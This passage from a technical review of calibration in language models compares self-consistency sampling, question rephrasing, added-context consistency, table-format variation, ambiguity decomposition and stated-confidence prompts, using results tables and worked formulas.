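For this to work, the model only has to know which answers it is likely to give, not which one is right, so researchers can test the condition without labels. Nakkiran and colleagues trained a small add-on for each of five Qwen2.5 base models to predict the distribution of the model's final answers from the question alone. They did this on grade-school mathematics for short answers, full sentences and step-by-step reasoning. Calibration was poor where the add-on predicted badly, which happened with step-by-step reasoning and with full sentences from the smallest model.

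The theory also applies only to questions that resemble the training data. Nakkiran and colleagues expect it to fail on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, though they didn't test this. A model that has learned to predict what people write may repeat a popular mistake in nearly every sample.

Instruction tuning doesn't necessarily break calibration. The base Mistral-7B model and a version fine-tuned on example answers were both better calibrated than a version with additional training on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. Training on example answers uses the same log loss as pretraining, so the theory applies to it, but preference training uses a different objective. Lyu and colleagues found worse Brier scores after ordinary instruction tuning, as the Olmo rows show, but those scores also depend on accuracy.

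Reasoning made base models underconfident on mathematics. On grade-school problems, the most common answer was almost always right, but it often had only a slim majority of the samples. Instruction-tuned models that reasoned were also underconfident on these problems, but overconfident on harder ones.

This is compatible with the better Brier scores that Lyu and colleagues found when large models explained their reasoning. Suppose reasoning makes the majority answer right 98% of the time with an agreement of 0.7, while direct answers are right 30% of the time with an agreement of 0.3. The reasoned answers are underconfident by 0.28, but their Brier score is 0.10, which is better than the 0.21 of the perfectly calibrated direct answers.

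Nakkiran and colleagues found no relation between accuracy and calibration error among base models that answered directly. The better Brier scores of larger models in Lyu and colleagues' experiments may therefore come mostly from higher accuracy.

### What a few samples can show

With $k$ samples, the share that match a given answer can take only $k+1$ values. With five samples, the share must be 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 or 1, so a confidence of 0.9 is impossible. The share also varies by chance. If the model gives an answer 70% of the time, the standard deviation of its observed share is about 0.20 with five samples and 0.07 with 40.

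Choosing the largest group also raises the confidence. Suppose the model is evenly split between two answers. Five samples must divide 5–0, 4–1 or 3–2, so the confidence is at least 0.6 and averages 0.69. On a four-option question, at least two of five samples must match, so even random guessing gives a confidence of at least 0.4. These effects shrink with more samples.

For GPT-3.5, Lyu and colleagues found that three to five samples gave much better Brier scores than one. The scores levelled off after 15 to 20 samples on three of the four datasets they checked. (The section on competing answers compares 100 samples with a method that makes ten calls.)

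Arana and colleagues tested how far five samples go with GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5. They call their measure answer instability, and it is the plain entropy of the extracted answers. Five samples can split in only seven ways, so it has seven possible values. Across 130 prompts and four models, the results were:

| Samples | Cases | Majority answer wrong |
|---|---|---|
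| All five agree | 421 | 40 (9.5%) |
| Any disagreement | 99 | 61 (61.6%) |

A single disagreement was therefore a useful warning sign. But if the share of answers that agree were used as the confidence, it would be 1.0 for all 421 unanimous cases, and only 90.5% of those were right. These cases alone would add 0.077 to the ECE.

AUROC ranged from 0.643 for GPT-4o, which made few errors, to 0.799 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. It was 0.680 on grade-school mathematics, 0.656 on multiple-choice questions and 0.963 on following format instructions, such as writing a list without digits. For the format instructions, the "answer" that Arana and colleagues extracted was whether the response had followed the instruction. A program that can check this for one response doesn't need a confidence estimate, so the 0.963 is less impressive than it looks.

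They also report that instability did about as well as semantic entropy. This was almost guaranteed, since their version of semantic entropy grouped the same samples by exact match. The result supports exact matching for letters and numbers but doesn't show whether it works for sentences.

### Repeated mistakes

More samples don't help when the model gives the same wrong answer every time. In *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026), all three additional samples agreed with the wrong answer in four of DeepSeek's nine errors on trivia questions and two of Claude Sonnet's eight. The samples often repeated the same misconception in different words.

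Semantic entropy has the same weakness, as Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge. Althoubi cites a 2025 experiment by Tan and colleagues that separated errors repeated in all 15 samples from errors that varied. Semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.88 on the varying errors but only 0.46 on the repeated ones, slightly worse than guessing. An error repeated in every sample has an entropy of zero, so it looks at least as certain as any correct answer.

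Such errors can be common on hard questions. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) analysed 50 sampled answers per question on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options each. The table gives three of the tested conditions.

| Model | Average agreement | Majority answer right | ECE | Wrong when agreement is at least 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini, direct | 0.80 | 52% | 0.30 | 39% |
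| GPT-4.1-mini, step by step | 0.79 | 58% | 0.22 | 28% |
| GPT-4.1, direct | 0.89 | 48% | 0.41 | 48% |

GPT-4.1's sampled answers agreed with each other more than the smaller model's did, but they were no more accurate. GPT-4.1 was also overconfident on competition mathematics, where the answer can be any whole number from 0 to 999, so a small number of options can't fully explain its overconfidence. Step-by-step reasoning lowered the smaller model's ECE mostly by making it more accurate, since its average agreement hardly changed.

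The samples came from 53 participants in a university course, who wrote their own prompts and didn't record the exact model versions. Ding therefore repeated the comparison of the two models on 48 questions with fixed versions and one prompt. GPT-4.1 again had an average agreement of 0.89, an accuracy of 48% and an ECE of 0.41.

Reasoning can also make the errors that remain more alike. Althoubi compared two Qwen3 models with their reasoning mode on and off, drawing eight samples per problem. For a problem with $n$ wrong samples, of which $n_a$ give wrong answer $a$, the chance that two of them match is

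$$C = \sum_a \frac{n_a(n_a - 1)}{n(n-1)}.$$

Reasoning raised the average of this number in all ten combinations of model and test set. For the eight-billion-parameter model, it rose from 0.379 to 0.509 on mathematics problems and from 0.650 to 0.771 on GPQA Diamond. The problems left unsolved with reasoning are also fewer and harder, which could have caused the increase. But the number still rose in all nine usable comparisons when Althoubi kept only problems on which the model gave at least two wrong answers both with and without reasoning.

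The overall effect on confidence is less clear, because reasoning also made errors rarer. Averaged over the ten combinations, the share of problems on which fewer than half the samples were right fell from 36.9% to 13.6%. A reasoning model's majority answer is therefore wrong less often, but when it is wrong, the samples are more likely to agree strongly on it.

Some of the agreement may come from the prompt. Ding also shuffled the answer options on GPQA Diamond, and Althoubi reports that the majority answer's accuracy fell from 50% to 29%, which suggests that many samples had agreed on an option's position rather than its content. No number of samples from one fixed prompt can reveal this, so one also has to reorder the options or reword the question.

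## Asking the same question in different words

A model can give the same answer in ten samples out of ten and still change it when someone rewords the question. In an example from *SPUQ* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), GPT-3 was asked whether the rapper Jay-Z will reach 60 before Kendrick Lamar, who is much younger, and answered "No" with a probability of 92%. Resampling that prompt would mostly have repeated the mistake. Four rewordings produced two "Yes" and two "No" answers, each with a probability of at least 83%.

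Turning this into a confidence takes three steps:

1. Write several versions of the question, usually with a language model.
2. Get an answer to each version.
3. Pool the answers, for example by returning the most common one and using its share as the confidence.

The last step is the same as in self-consistency, but the answers come from different prompts, so the share also reflects how much the answer depends on phrasing.

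Cox, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping from Meaning*, define what the procedure tries to estimate. If $Q(t_i)$ is the distribution of a model's answers to wording $t_i$, the distribution for the meaning $c$ that all $m$ wordings share is their average:

$$Q(c) = \frac{1}{m} \sum_{i=1}^{m} Q(t_i).$$

Suppose half the wordings of a question make a model answer Paris every time, and the other half make it answer Lyon every time. Resampling any single wording gives a confidence of 1, whereas sampling across wordings gives about 0.5. (The formula counts all wordings equally, although people use some far more often than others.)

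The average needn't be calibrated, but it does have one guaranteed advantage. Let $p_i$ be the probability of a given answer under wording $i$, $\bar{p}$ the average of these probabilities, and $o$ the outcome (1 if the answer is correct, 0 if not). Then

$$(\bar{p} - o)^2 = \frac{1}{m}\sum_i (p_i - o)^2 - \frac{1}{m}\sum_i (p_i - \bar{p})^2.$$

The left side is the Brier penalty for the pooled probability, which equals the average penalty for the separate wordings minus the variance between them. If two wordings give a correct answer probabilities of 0.9 and 0.3, their penalties are 0.01 and 0.49, which average 0.25. The pooled probability of 0.6 has a penalty of 0.16. Pooling therefore beats a randomly chosen wording on average, but it may not beat the original wording, which could be the one that gave 0.9. This distinction matters because the experiments don't all use the same baseline.

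### Four kinds of rewriting

Yang, Chen and Pitas (2024), in *Just rephrase it!*, tested four instructions for rewriting multiple-choice science questions:

- "Reword" replaces words with synonyms and keeps the sentence structure.
- "Rephrase" changes the structure and possibly some of the words.
- "Paraphrase" rebuilds the question, often completely.
- "Expansion" adds detail or context.

Three open models, Mistral-7B and two versions of Llama 2, each rewrote the questions and answered ten rewrites of each question. The rewriting prompt left out the answer options so that they couldn't influence the new wording. In the main experiment, the models always gave their most probable response, so the same wording would always produce the same answer, and all the variation came from the rewriting.

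The table gives the results for Mistral-7B on ARC-Challenge, a set of difficult grade-school science questions.

| Source of the confidence | Accuracy | ECE | Brier score (0 to 2) | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One answer, treated as certain | 0.742 | 0.258 | 0.517 | 0.5 |
| Reword | 0.619 | 0.120 | 0.512 | 0.846 |
| Rephrase | 0.555 | 0.125 | 0.571 | 0.817 |
| Paraphrase | 0.525 | 0.102 | 0.592 | 0.827 |
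| Expansion | 0.602 | 0.133 | 0.509 | 0.847 |
| Probabilities of the answer letters | 0.742 | 0.252 | 0.503 | 0.741 |
| Original wording, sampled repeatedly | 0.746 | 0.272 | 0.511 | 0.600 |
| Rephrase, with sampled answers | 0.640 | 0.106 | 0.485 | 0.820 |

Expansion lowered ECE from 0.258 to 0.133, but almost any method that sometimes reports a confidence below 1 would have a better ECE than the baseline in the first row. That baseline gives every answer a confidence of 1, so its ECE equals its error rate, $1 - 0.742$, and its AUROC has to be 0.5.

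Expansion also lowered accuracy by 14 percentage points, which is a large drop. The Brier score, which takes accuracy into account, barely improved, from 0.517 to 0.509. (This version of the score adds up the squared errors over all the answer options. A wrong answer given with certainty gets the maximum of 2, with 1 for the chosen option and 1 for the correct one.) With "rephrase" and "paraphrase", the Brier score got worse.

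A constant confidence provides a tougher comparison. Someone who knew that Mistral-7B gets 74.2% of these questions right could keep its original answers, assign each a probability of 0.742, and divide the rest evenly among the other three options. The Brier score would be

$$1 - 0.742^2 - 3 \times 0.086^2 \approx 0.43,$$

which is clearly better than the 0.51 from rewriting. By the same calculation, a constant confidence would beat the best kind of rewriting in eight of the nine combinations of model and test set. It requires an estimate of the accuracy, of course, and it can't separate right answers from wrong ones.

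Rewriting the question gave an AUROC of 0.847 for Mistral-7B, well above the 0.741 from the model's letter probabilities, and the best kind of rewriting had a higher AUROC than letter probabilities in all nine combinations. Some of that advantage may be artificial, though. If a rewrite garbles a question that the model could have answered, the answers are likely to vary, and the method is counted as correctly flagging an error that it caused.

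The accuracy losses varied a lot between models. On another set of science questions, "rephrase" raised the accuracy of the larger Llama 2 model from 41.8% to 42.8%. Averaged over models and test sets, ECE and AUROC improved with more rewrites while accuracy fell slightly, and the Brier score was best at about five rewrites. Yang and colleagues suggest that some rewrites may have destroyed the question's meaning.

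They also repeated the experiment with answers sampled at random from the 40 most probable tokens at each step, which allows a fairer comparison between rewriting a question and resampling its original wording. For Mistral-7B on ARC-Challenge, the best Brier score was 0.485 with rewriting and 0.511 with resampling alone. For the larger Llama 2 model, even the best rewriting worsened the score from 0.679 to 0.725. The best kind of rewriting beat resampling on Brier score in only three of the nine combinations.

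### Recovering a hidden probability

Yang and colleagues also offer a theory of why rewriting should work when a model returns only text. It concerns a question with two possible answers, A and B. Inside the model, the last layer turns the question into a list of numbers $z$, and the probability of A depends on a single score $m$ computed from that list, which is positive when the model favours A:

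$$P(A \mid z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-m}}.$$

A user with black-box access sees only the answer, which is A whenever $m$ is above zero. Now suppose that each rewrite shifts the score by a random amount $\varepsilon$. The answer is still A when $m + \varepsilon > 0$, so the share of rewrites answered with A is $P(\varepsilon > -m)$. If $\varepsilon$ follows a logistic distribution (a bell-shaped curve with slightly heavier tails than the normal one) with mean 0 and scale 1, then

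$$P(\varepsilon > -m) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-m}},$$

which is exactly the probability that the user couldn't see. For example, with a score of 1.1, the model's probability for A is 0.75. The original wording always gets the answer A, but a quarter of the rewrites shift the score by less than −1.1 and get the answer B.

If the noise has scale $s$, the share of A answers becomes $1/(1 + e^{-m/s})$. In the example, it would be 0.90 with $s = 0.5$ and 0.63 with $s = 2$. So $s$ has the same effect as the fitted number $T$ in temperature scaling. Bolder rewriting makes the confidence less extreme, as does the further noise from sampling the answers at random. Temperature scaling fits $T$ on labelled answers, whereas here the scale depends on how the rewriting model phrases the question. Yang and colleagues partly controlled the scale through the rewriting model's sampling temperature, which they chose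 to balance accuracy against calibration.

In the one plotted case, Mistral-7B with expansion on ARC-Challenge, the measured noise was close to logistic. But under the proposition, rewriting recovers only the model's own probability, which could itself be badly calibrated. The letter probabilities in the table had an ECE of 0.252, hardly better than treating every answer as certain. If rewriting had reproduced those probabilities exactly, its ECE would have been about the same. Its much lower ECE of 0.133 must have come from estimates that differed from the hidden probability, probably because the noise had a larger scale.

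The zero-mean assumption also obscures that the score $m$ in the proof belongs to the average rewrite, not to the original question. If most rewrites leave out the same detail, the share of A answers will estimate the model's probability for a question without that detail.

### Two ways of pooling

Accuracy doesn't have to change at all if the rewrites serve only to measure confidence. Gao and colleagues return the answer $y_0$ to the original question $x_0$ and use the answers $y_1, \dots, y_k$ to rewrites $x_1, \dots, x_k$ to score it. Their first rule measures how similar the other answers are to the original one:

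$$c_{\text{inter}} = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{k} w_i \, s(y_0, y_i)}{\sum_{i=1}^{k} w_i}.$$

Here $s$ measures text similarity from 0 to 1, and the weight $w_i$ is the similarity between the rewrite and the original question, so less similar rewrites count for less. Suppose one rewrite has a weight of 0.9 and gets the original answer, while another has a weight of 0.3 and gets a completely different one. The confidence is $0.9/1.2 = 0.75$ instead of the 0.5 that equal weights would give.

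The second rule averages a separate confidence $c(x_i, y_i)$ from each version, which can be a token probability or a number that the model states:

$$c_{\text{intra}} = \frac{1}{k+1} \sum_{i=0}^{k} c(x_i, y_i).$$

In the Jay-Z example, two of the four rewrites got the original answer, so the first rule with equal weights gives "No" a confidence of 50%. The second rule gives 92%, the average of 92%, 83%, 97%, 94% and 95%. This figure shows none of the disagreement between the answers because it averages the model's confidence in "No" with its confidence in "Yes". Averaging the probability of one fixed answer over all versions would be a simple fix, but it requires token probabilities. Even so, neither rule was best in all the experiments, and Gao and colleagues recommend trying both.

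They tested five models from OpenAI and Google on four question-answering datasets. Besides rephrasing the question, they tried adding meaningless tokens such as extra question marks, changing the system message (the general instructions a chat model receives before the question), and changing the sampling temperature. The method reduced ECE by 50% on average compared with the baselines. On a summarization task, GPT-3's ECE fell from 0.393 with ordinary resampling to 0.214 with the method, and ChatGPT's fell from 0.406 to 0.209. Most of the benefit came with the first five rewrites.

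It's unclear how much of the gain came from the rewording. For each model and dataset, Gao and colleagues chose the kind of prompt change, the temperature and the pooling rule that gave the lowest ECE on 30 labelled examples. For GPT-4 on questions about common misconceptions, they did this with five different sets of examples. With three sets, they chose rephrasing with the temperature raised by 0.3, which had a test ECE of 0.082. With the fourth, they chose rephrasing with the temperature raised by 1.3 (ECE 0.102), and with the fifth, meaningless tokens with the same increase (ECE 0.103). All five choices included a higher temperature, which Lamb and colleagues found can improve calibration without any rewriting. Among the three ways of changing the prompt, rephrasing had the lowest ECE in more than half the tests.

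The ECE in these experiments is also an unweighted average over bins, so a bin with three answers counts as much as one with 300. This makes the ECE values hard to compare with those from other papers.

Averaging confidences over rephrasings has had some success outside question answering. Zollo and Zemel (2025), in *Confidence Calibration in Vision-Language-Action Models*, studied models that turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. The robot follows the original instruction, such as "pick up the coffee cup". The program also computes the model's confidence under rewordings, such as "grab the mug", and averages the results. They report that this consistently reduced calibration error across four models. The experiments were simulated, but they suggest that wording also affects models' confidence in tasks other than question answering.

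### New wordings or more samples

Rephrasing a question is worthwhile only if answers to different wordings are more informative than the same number of answers to one wording. Cox and colleagues tested this by fixing the total number of answers at six or twelve and varying how many wordings they used and how many times they sampled each. For example, twelve answers could come from one wording sampled twelve times or four wordings sampled three times each.

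They measured uncertainty by representing each answer as a list of numbers, arranged so that answers with similar meanings get similar lists, and adding up the variances of those numbers. The total splits exactly into two parts:

$$U_{\text{total}} = U_{\text{within}} + U_{\text{between}}.$$

The first part is the average variance among answers to the same wording, and the second is the variance between the average answers to different wordings. For example, if Paris is coded as 1 and Lyon as 0, and one wording always gets Paris while another always gets Lyon, the first part is 0 and the second is 0.25. If both wordings get each city half the time, the first part is 0.25 and the second is 0. The total is the same in both cases, but resampling one wording would reveal the uncertainty only in the second case.

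The table gives the AUROC for detecting wrong answers from the total variance of twelve answers.

| Wordings × samples of each | GPT-3.5, trivia | GPT-3.5, search questions | Llama 2 base, trivia | Llama 2 chat, trivia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 × 12 | 0.835 | 0.692 | 0.875 | 0.792 |
| 2 × 6 | 0.850 | 0.702 | 0.878 | 0.818 |
| 3 × 4 | 0.864 | 0.708 | 0.881 | 0.828 |
| 4 × 3 | 0.874 | 0.711 | 0.881 | 0.825 |
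| 6 × 2 | 0.864 | 0.720 | 0.881 | 0.836 |

Spreading the samples over more wordings helped GPT-3.5 and the chat version of Llama 2. For GPT-3.5 on trivia, six answers to six different wordings gave a slightly higher AUROC (0.849) than twelve answers to one wording (0.835). This comparison leaves out the work of writing the rephrasings, but one call can produce all of them, as in the experiments by Gao and colleagues.

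The advantage doesn't depend on the new uncertainty measure. With six answers per trivia question, the score for semantic entropy rose from 0.756 with one wording to 0.803 with six. On the search questions, it rose only from 0.602 to 0.620.

The base version of Llama 2 gained almost nothing. Cox and colleagues attribute this to the chat version's additional training on human preferences, which seems to make it more sensitive to phrasing. With two wordings and six samples of each, variance between wordings made up 38.0% of the chat model's total variance on trivia and 34.0% of the base model's. The share would be about 16.7% for a model whose answers didn't depend on phrasing, because the averages of two small samples differ by chance. So the base model was also sensitive to phrasing, but less than the chat model. This fits the finding by Nakkiran and colleagues that base models are better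 calibrated than models with preference training, although Cox and colleagues use "calibration" to mean AUROC and don't report calibration error.

They also report that rephrasing and raising the sampling temperature both improved AUROC, but only raising the temperature lowered accuracy. The rephrasing result seems to contradict the large accuracy losses for Mistral-7B, but the two experiments differ in several ways.

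The most important difference between the studies is probably the baseline. Yang and colleagues compare rewrites with the original question. Cox and colleagues compare several rephrasings with one randomly chosen rephrasing, sampled the same number of times. If rephrasing makes questions harder to understand, it affects both sides of the second comparison equally, so the comparison doesn't reveal the harm. Cox and colleagues' results show that several rephrasings are better than one, but not that they are as accurate as the original question.

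The rewriting also differed. In the first experiment, models with 7 or 13 billion parameters rewrote their own questions, mostly at a sampling temperature of 1.5, and one instruction told them to add context. Cox and colleagues asked for questions with the same meaning, but they don't name the model that wrote them. They measured the effect on accuracy with GPT-3.5, which may handle odd phrasing better than a small open model. Their questions were short and factual, such as who became British prime minister after Arthur Balfour. A multiple-choice question is easier to damage, because the new wording has to fit four answer options that the rewriting model wasn't shown.

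### When a rewrite changes the question

Some of the published rewrites distort the original question. One science question asks which part of the digestive system "first causes chemical changes to food", and the answer is saliva in the mouth. The larger Llama 2 model rewrote it to ask which part has "the most significant logic-based influence" on breaking food down before the body absorbs nutrients. This omits "first", so the small intestine becomes a sensible answer. The smaller Llama 2 model's paraphrase asked which digestive organ releases enzymes that lead to "nutrient extraction and energy release". That wording steers the reader toward the two options that mention enzymes, both of which are wrong.

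When rewrites change the meaning of a question, a model that answers them correctly will give answers that differ from its correct answer to the original, which lowers confidence in that answer. If all the rewrites change the question in the same way, the model's answers may agree strongly with each other but answer a different question.

Wu, Jiang and Aragam (2026) make this their main objection to rephrasing in *Is This Your Final Answer?*. Averaged over 16 models, agreement across rephrasings had a worse ECE and a worse AUROC than ordinary self-consistency on all six of their benchmarks, which covered mathematics, general knowledge, biographies and computer code. The differences were fairly small, at 0.015 to 0.047 for ECE and 0.009 to 0.034 for AUROC. The comparison doesn't isolate lost meaning as the cause, but it does suggest that the baseline matters, since self-consistency here samples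 the original prompt rather than a random rephrasing. They also cite a 2025 study by Lunardi and colleagues in which accuracy dropped significantly on rephrased questions.

Their alternative leaves the question alone and puts a harmless sentence in front of it. Before asking which EP the singer Rosalía released in 2019, the prompt might say, "An artist might release an EP during any year of their career." The sentence has to be on the same topic without giving any help with the answer. They then sample 30 answers to the original prompt and 30 answers to prompts with added sentences, and compute

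$$\text{C3}(x) = 1 - D\big(P(Y \mid x),\, P^{\mathcal{E}}(Y \mid x)\big),$$

where $P(Y \mid x)$ is the distribution of answers to the original prompt, $P^{\mathcal{E}}(Y \mid x)$ is the distribution with added sentences, and $D$ is a distance between 0 and 1. C3 stands for cross-contextual consistency.

It had a better ECE and AUROC than self-consistency on all six benchmarks. On mathematical word problems, AUROC rose from 0.861 to 0.917 and ECE fell from 0.142 to 0.072. On hard factual questions, AUROC rose less, from 0.792 to 0.823, but ECE fell more, from 0.393 to 0.166. Much of that drop may come from the scale of the distance $D$, since any rescaling that lowers scores will help on questions that models usually get wrong.

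C3 also has a conceptual weakness as a confidence score, because it measures how much the answers shift when the context changes, not how much they agree with each other. If a model answers Paris half the time and Lyon half the time, both with and without the added sentence, the two distributions are identical and the score is 1, even though the model isn't certain of either city. The experiments suggest that this happens too rarely to spoil the average results, but a C3 of 0.9 still doesn't mean that an answer has a 90% chance of being right.

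Someone who wants to keep rephrasing can discard bad rewrites or give them less weight. The first pooling rule of Gao and colleagues down-weights them automatically using text similarity, which is a crude test of meaning. "Who succeeded Arthur Balfour as prime minister?" and "Whom did Arthur Balfour succeed as prime minister?" share almost all their words, but the answer to the first is Henry Campbell-Bannerman and the answer to the second is Lord Salisbury. An expansion that preserves the meaning may share far fewer words with the original and get a lower weight. Using an entailment model to check whether each version implies the other would be a stricter test, but it would require extra calls and the model would make some errors of its own.

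Another way to avoid the problem is to make only changes that can't affect the content, such as reordering the options of a multiple-choice question. For questions about tables, *Calibrated Confidence Estimation for Tabular Question Answering* (Voss, 2026) writes the same table in four formats (Markdown, HTML, JSON and CSV). The model answers the question once with each format at a sampling temperature of 0, and the confidence is the share of answers that match the most common one. A program can convert the table, so the method doesn't need a model to do the rewriting, and every format contains the same data.

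On 2,000 questions about Wikipedia tables, using this method instead of stated confidence lowered the ECE of Llama-3.3-70B from 0.302 to 0.169 and raised its AUROC from 0.523 to 0.737. An answer was right more than 85% of the time when all four formats led to it, and less than 40% of the time when fewer than three did.

Stated confidence is a weak competitor on these questions, so resampling makes a better comparison. The results on a harder set of 836 table questions were:

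| Model | AUROC: four formats | AUROC: five samples | ECE: four formats | ECE: five samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.776 | 0.854 | 0.295 | 0.223 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.794 | 0.814 | 0.132 | 0.105 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.776 | 0.828 | 0.371 | 0.323 |

Voss says that the method matches resampling with four calls instead of five, and this is roughly true for Llama-3.3-70B's answers about Wikipedia tables. On the harder questions, the method was worse for all three models, and Llama-3.3-70B's accuracy was also lower (34.3% against 42.5%). But the formats seem to provide some information that resampling misses. For Llama-3.3-70B, combining agreement across formats with self-consistency and semantic entropy raised the AUROC from 0.742 for self-consistency alone to 0.819.

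Safe changes may be too mild in other settings. Cox and colleagues compared rephrasing the question, adding meaningless tokens and altering the system message. All three improved AUROC, but rephrasing improved it most. A change that leaves the question's words intact can't reveal a mistake that depends on those words. It's worth checking the rewrites on some labelled questions before relying on rephrasing. If answers to single rewrites are noticeably less accurate than answers to the original question, the rewrites are probably losing information.

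### When the question is ambiguous

Agreement can also be low because the question is ambiguous, even when the model knows the relevant facts. "Who is the president of this country?" has no definite answer until someone names the country. One rewrite might mention France and another the United States, and a model that knows both presidents will then give different answers.

Hou, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Decomposing Uncertainty for Large Language Models through Input Clarification Ensembling*, try to separate these two causes. A language model first writes several clarifications of the question, such as "This country refers to the US." The model under test then answers the question several times with each clarification attached, and a program computes the entropy $H$ of the answers. If $C$ is the clarification, the entropy of all the answers together splits into two parts:

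$$H(Y \mid X) = \underbrace{I(Y; C \mid X)}_{\text{due to ambiguity}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{C}\, H(Y \mid X, C)}_{\text{left after clarifying}}.$$

The second part is the average entropy of the answers once the question is clear. The first part is the rest of the total. It is the mutual information between answers and clarifications, which measures how much the answers change from one clarification to another.

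Suppose there are two equally likely clarifications, and the model always names one person for France and another for the United States. All the answers together have an entropy of $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$, but the entropy after clarifying is 0, so all of it comes from ambiguity. If the question had been clear and the model had guessed evenly between two names, the total would also have been 0.69, but all of it would have remained after clarifying. A user could fix the ambiguity by rewording the question, but fixing the guessing requires better information, such as a retrieved passage.

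This is nearly the same arithmetic as the split into parts within and between wordings, but the papers give the parts opposite names. "Epistemic" uncertainty comes from a lack of knowledge, while "aleatoric" uncertainty comes from the question or the data and would remain even with perfect knowledge. Cox and colleagues call variation between wordings epistemic, because their rephrasings should all have the same answer. Hou and colleagues call variation between clarifications aleatoric, because their clarifications should have different answers when the question is ambiguous. Both labels make sense only if the rewriting model produces the intended kind of rewrite. If a rephrasing narrows an ambiguous question to one reading, the model being tested will look more sensitive to phrasing than it is.

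Hou and colleagues tested the split by using it to detect ambiguous questions with GPT-3.5. On 200 questions that people had labelled as ambiguous or clear, the part of the uncertainty due to ambiguity had an AUROC of 0.717 when GPT-4 wrote the clarifications. Semantic entropy, which doesn't separate the two causes, scored 0.549. With clarifications written by people, AUROC rose to 0.898, so the main weakness was in writing the clarifications. Many of the ambiguities were subtle, and some were apparent only after reading a Wikipedia article or two. With GPT-4's clarifications, measured ambiguity averaged 0.67 for ambiguous questions and 0.28 for clear ones, where the ideal is 0. On a second dataset, with instructions that ChatGPT had made obviously ambiguous, AUROC was 0.813.

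Replacing the clarifications with rephrasings and using the total entropy to detect wrong answers gave an AUROC of 0.723 on 200 search questions, compared with 0.638 for semantic entropy from the original wording. On grade-school mathematics, the AUROC was 0.897 compared with 0.882, a difference too small to mean much with 200 problems.

Separating ambiguity from other sources of uncertainty is useful because a single confidence score doesn't show why the model is uncertain. If most of the uncertainty comes from ambiguity, a system can offer the user a few clarifications to choose from instead of declining to answer. In a simulation with ambiguous questions, the answers to generated clarifications included the one the user wanted more often than direct answers did, and generating more clarifications increased how often this happened.

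## Asking the model to state its confidence

Stated confidence needs only one answer per question, while resampling and rewording need several. It also needs only black-box access, so it is the cheapest measure for a hosted model. Its quality depends a lot on the prompt used to elicit it.

### Prompt designs

The common designs are easiest to see from samples:

- One number after the answer: "Read the question, provide your answer, and your confidence in this answer."
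- A separate second question: "How likely is the above answer to be correct?"
- Several guesses: "Provide your K best guesses and the probability that each is correct."
- A full distribution: "Divide 100% among these answers and 'none of the above'."
- Words: "Say how likely your answer is to be correct: almost certain, likely, ... or almost no chance."

Xiong, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?*, ask the second question in a new chat session, with the answer pasted in. They reason that people spot others' mistakes more easily than their own. Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023), in *Just Ask for Calibration*, ask the second question in the same conversation. Both versions resemble P(True), except that the model writes a number.

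Asking for several guesses borrows from a finding in psychology that people become less overconfident after considering alternatives. The stated probabilities don't have to add up to 1, so a model may give Paris 0.9 and Lyon 0.6. The next section covers normalizing over alternatives. If the prompt requires a total of 100%, a "none of the above" option matters, because without it the model can't assign any probability to all the listed answers being wrong. None of the five prompts that Xiong and colleagues list includes this option.

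One of those five has the model state its confidence in each step of the reasoning, then multiplies the values. Ten steps at 0.95 each give $0.95^{10} \approx 0.60$, so long solutions get low confidence even when the model is confident in every step.

When a model states its confidence in words, the phrases have to be converted into numbers. Tian and colleagues either used the average probability that 123 people had assigned to each phrase in a social media survey, or measured how often the model was right when it used the phrase on questions with known answers. The second method is a form of rescaling, so it needs labelled data.

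### Better calibrated than what?

Tian and colleagues tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4, two Claude models and a Llama 2 chat model, all trained on human feedback. They report that stated confidence is often better calibrated than the models' own probabilities. Most of these models didn't return token probabilities, though, so the researchers estimated these probabilities from ten samples, in effect comparing stated confidence with self-consistency.

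The table gives ECE on trivia, on science exam questions and on TruthfulQA, the set about common misconceptions.

| Confidence measure | GPT-3.5: trivia | Science | Misconceptions | GPT-4: trivia | Science | Misconceptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement among ten samples | 0.140 | 0.256 | 0.451 | 0.078 | 0.219 | 0.445 |
| One guess with a number | 0.068 | 0.234 | 0.389 | 0.024 | 0.201 | 0.350 |
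| Four guesses with numbers | 0.054 | 0.065 | 0.203 | 0.041 | 0.056 | 0.198 |
| Words, survey values | 0.062 | 0.166 | 0.306 | 0.051 | 0.148 | 0.241 |
| Words, measured accuracy | 0.058 | 0.064 | 0.125 | 0.056 | 0.028 | 0.082 |

Asking for four guesses made a large difference on the science questions. It probably changed the scale of the confidences more than how well they separated right answers from wrong ones, because GPT-3.5's Brier score after temperature scaling only improved from 0.214 to 0.209. On trivia, for three of the five models, agreement among sampled answers had a better Brier score after temperature scaling than any of the prompts asking for numbers. The gap was large for Claude 1, at 0.117 against 0.158 for the best of those prompts.

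When GPT-3.5 gave one guess, asking for its confidence in a second turn led to worse calibration than asking for the answer and confidence together. On trivia, the expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.131 with the second turn and 0.068 without it. When the model gave two guesses, the difference on trivia disappeared.

Asking for several guesses can worsen both accuracy and calibration on problems that need working out. In Xu, Zhu and Gao's *DirEAG* (2026), asking Qwen2.5-7B for five candidate answers to grade-school maths problems lowered its accuracy from 75.8% to 58.5% and raised its ECE from 0.215 to 0.302. Mistral-7B's accuracy fell from 52.6% to 7.3%. In some of its responses, the model listed its guesses first and then worked out the correct number, which wasn't the guess it had rated highest. For such problems, it's safer to have the model finish reasoning before it lists any guesses.

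### Why two early papers seem to disagree

Xiong and colleagues got less encouraging results when they tested GPT-3, GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Vicuna and Llama 2 on common sense, arithmetic, symbolic puzzles, law and ethics. The models mostly stated confidences between 80% and 100%, usually in multiples of five. On grade-school maths, their accuracy at each confidence level was far lower than the stated confidence.

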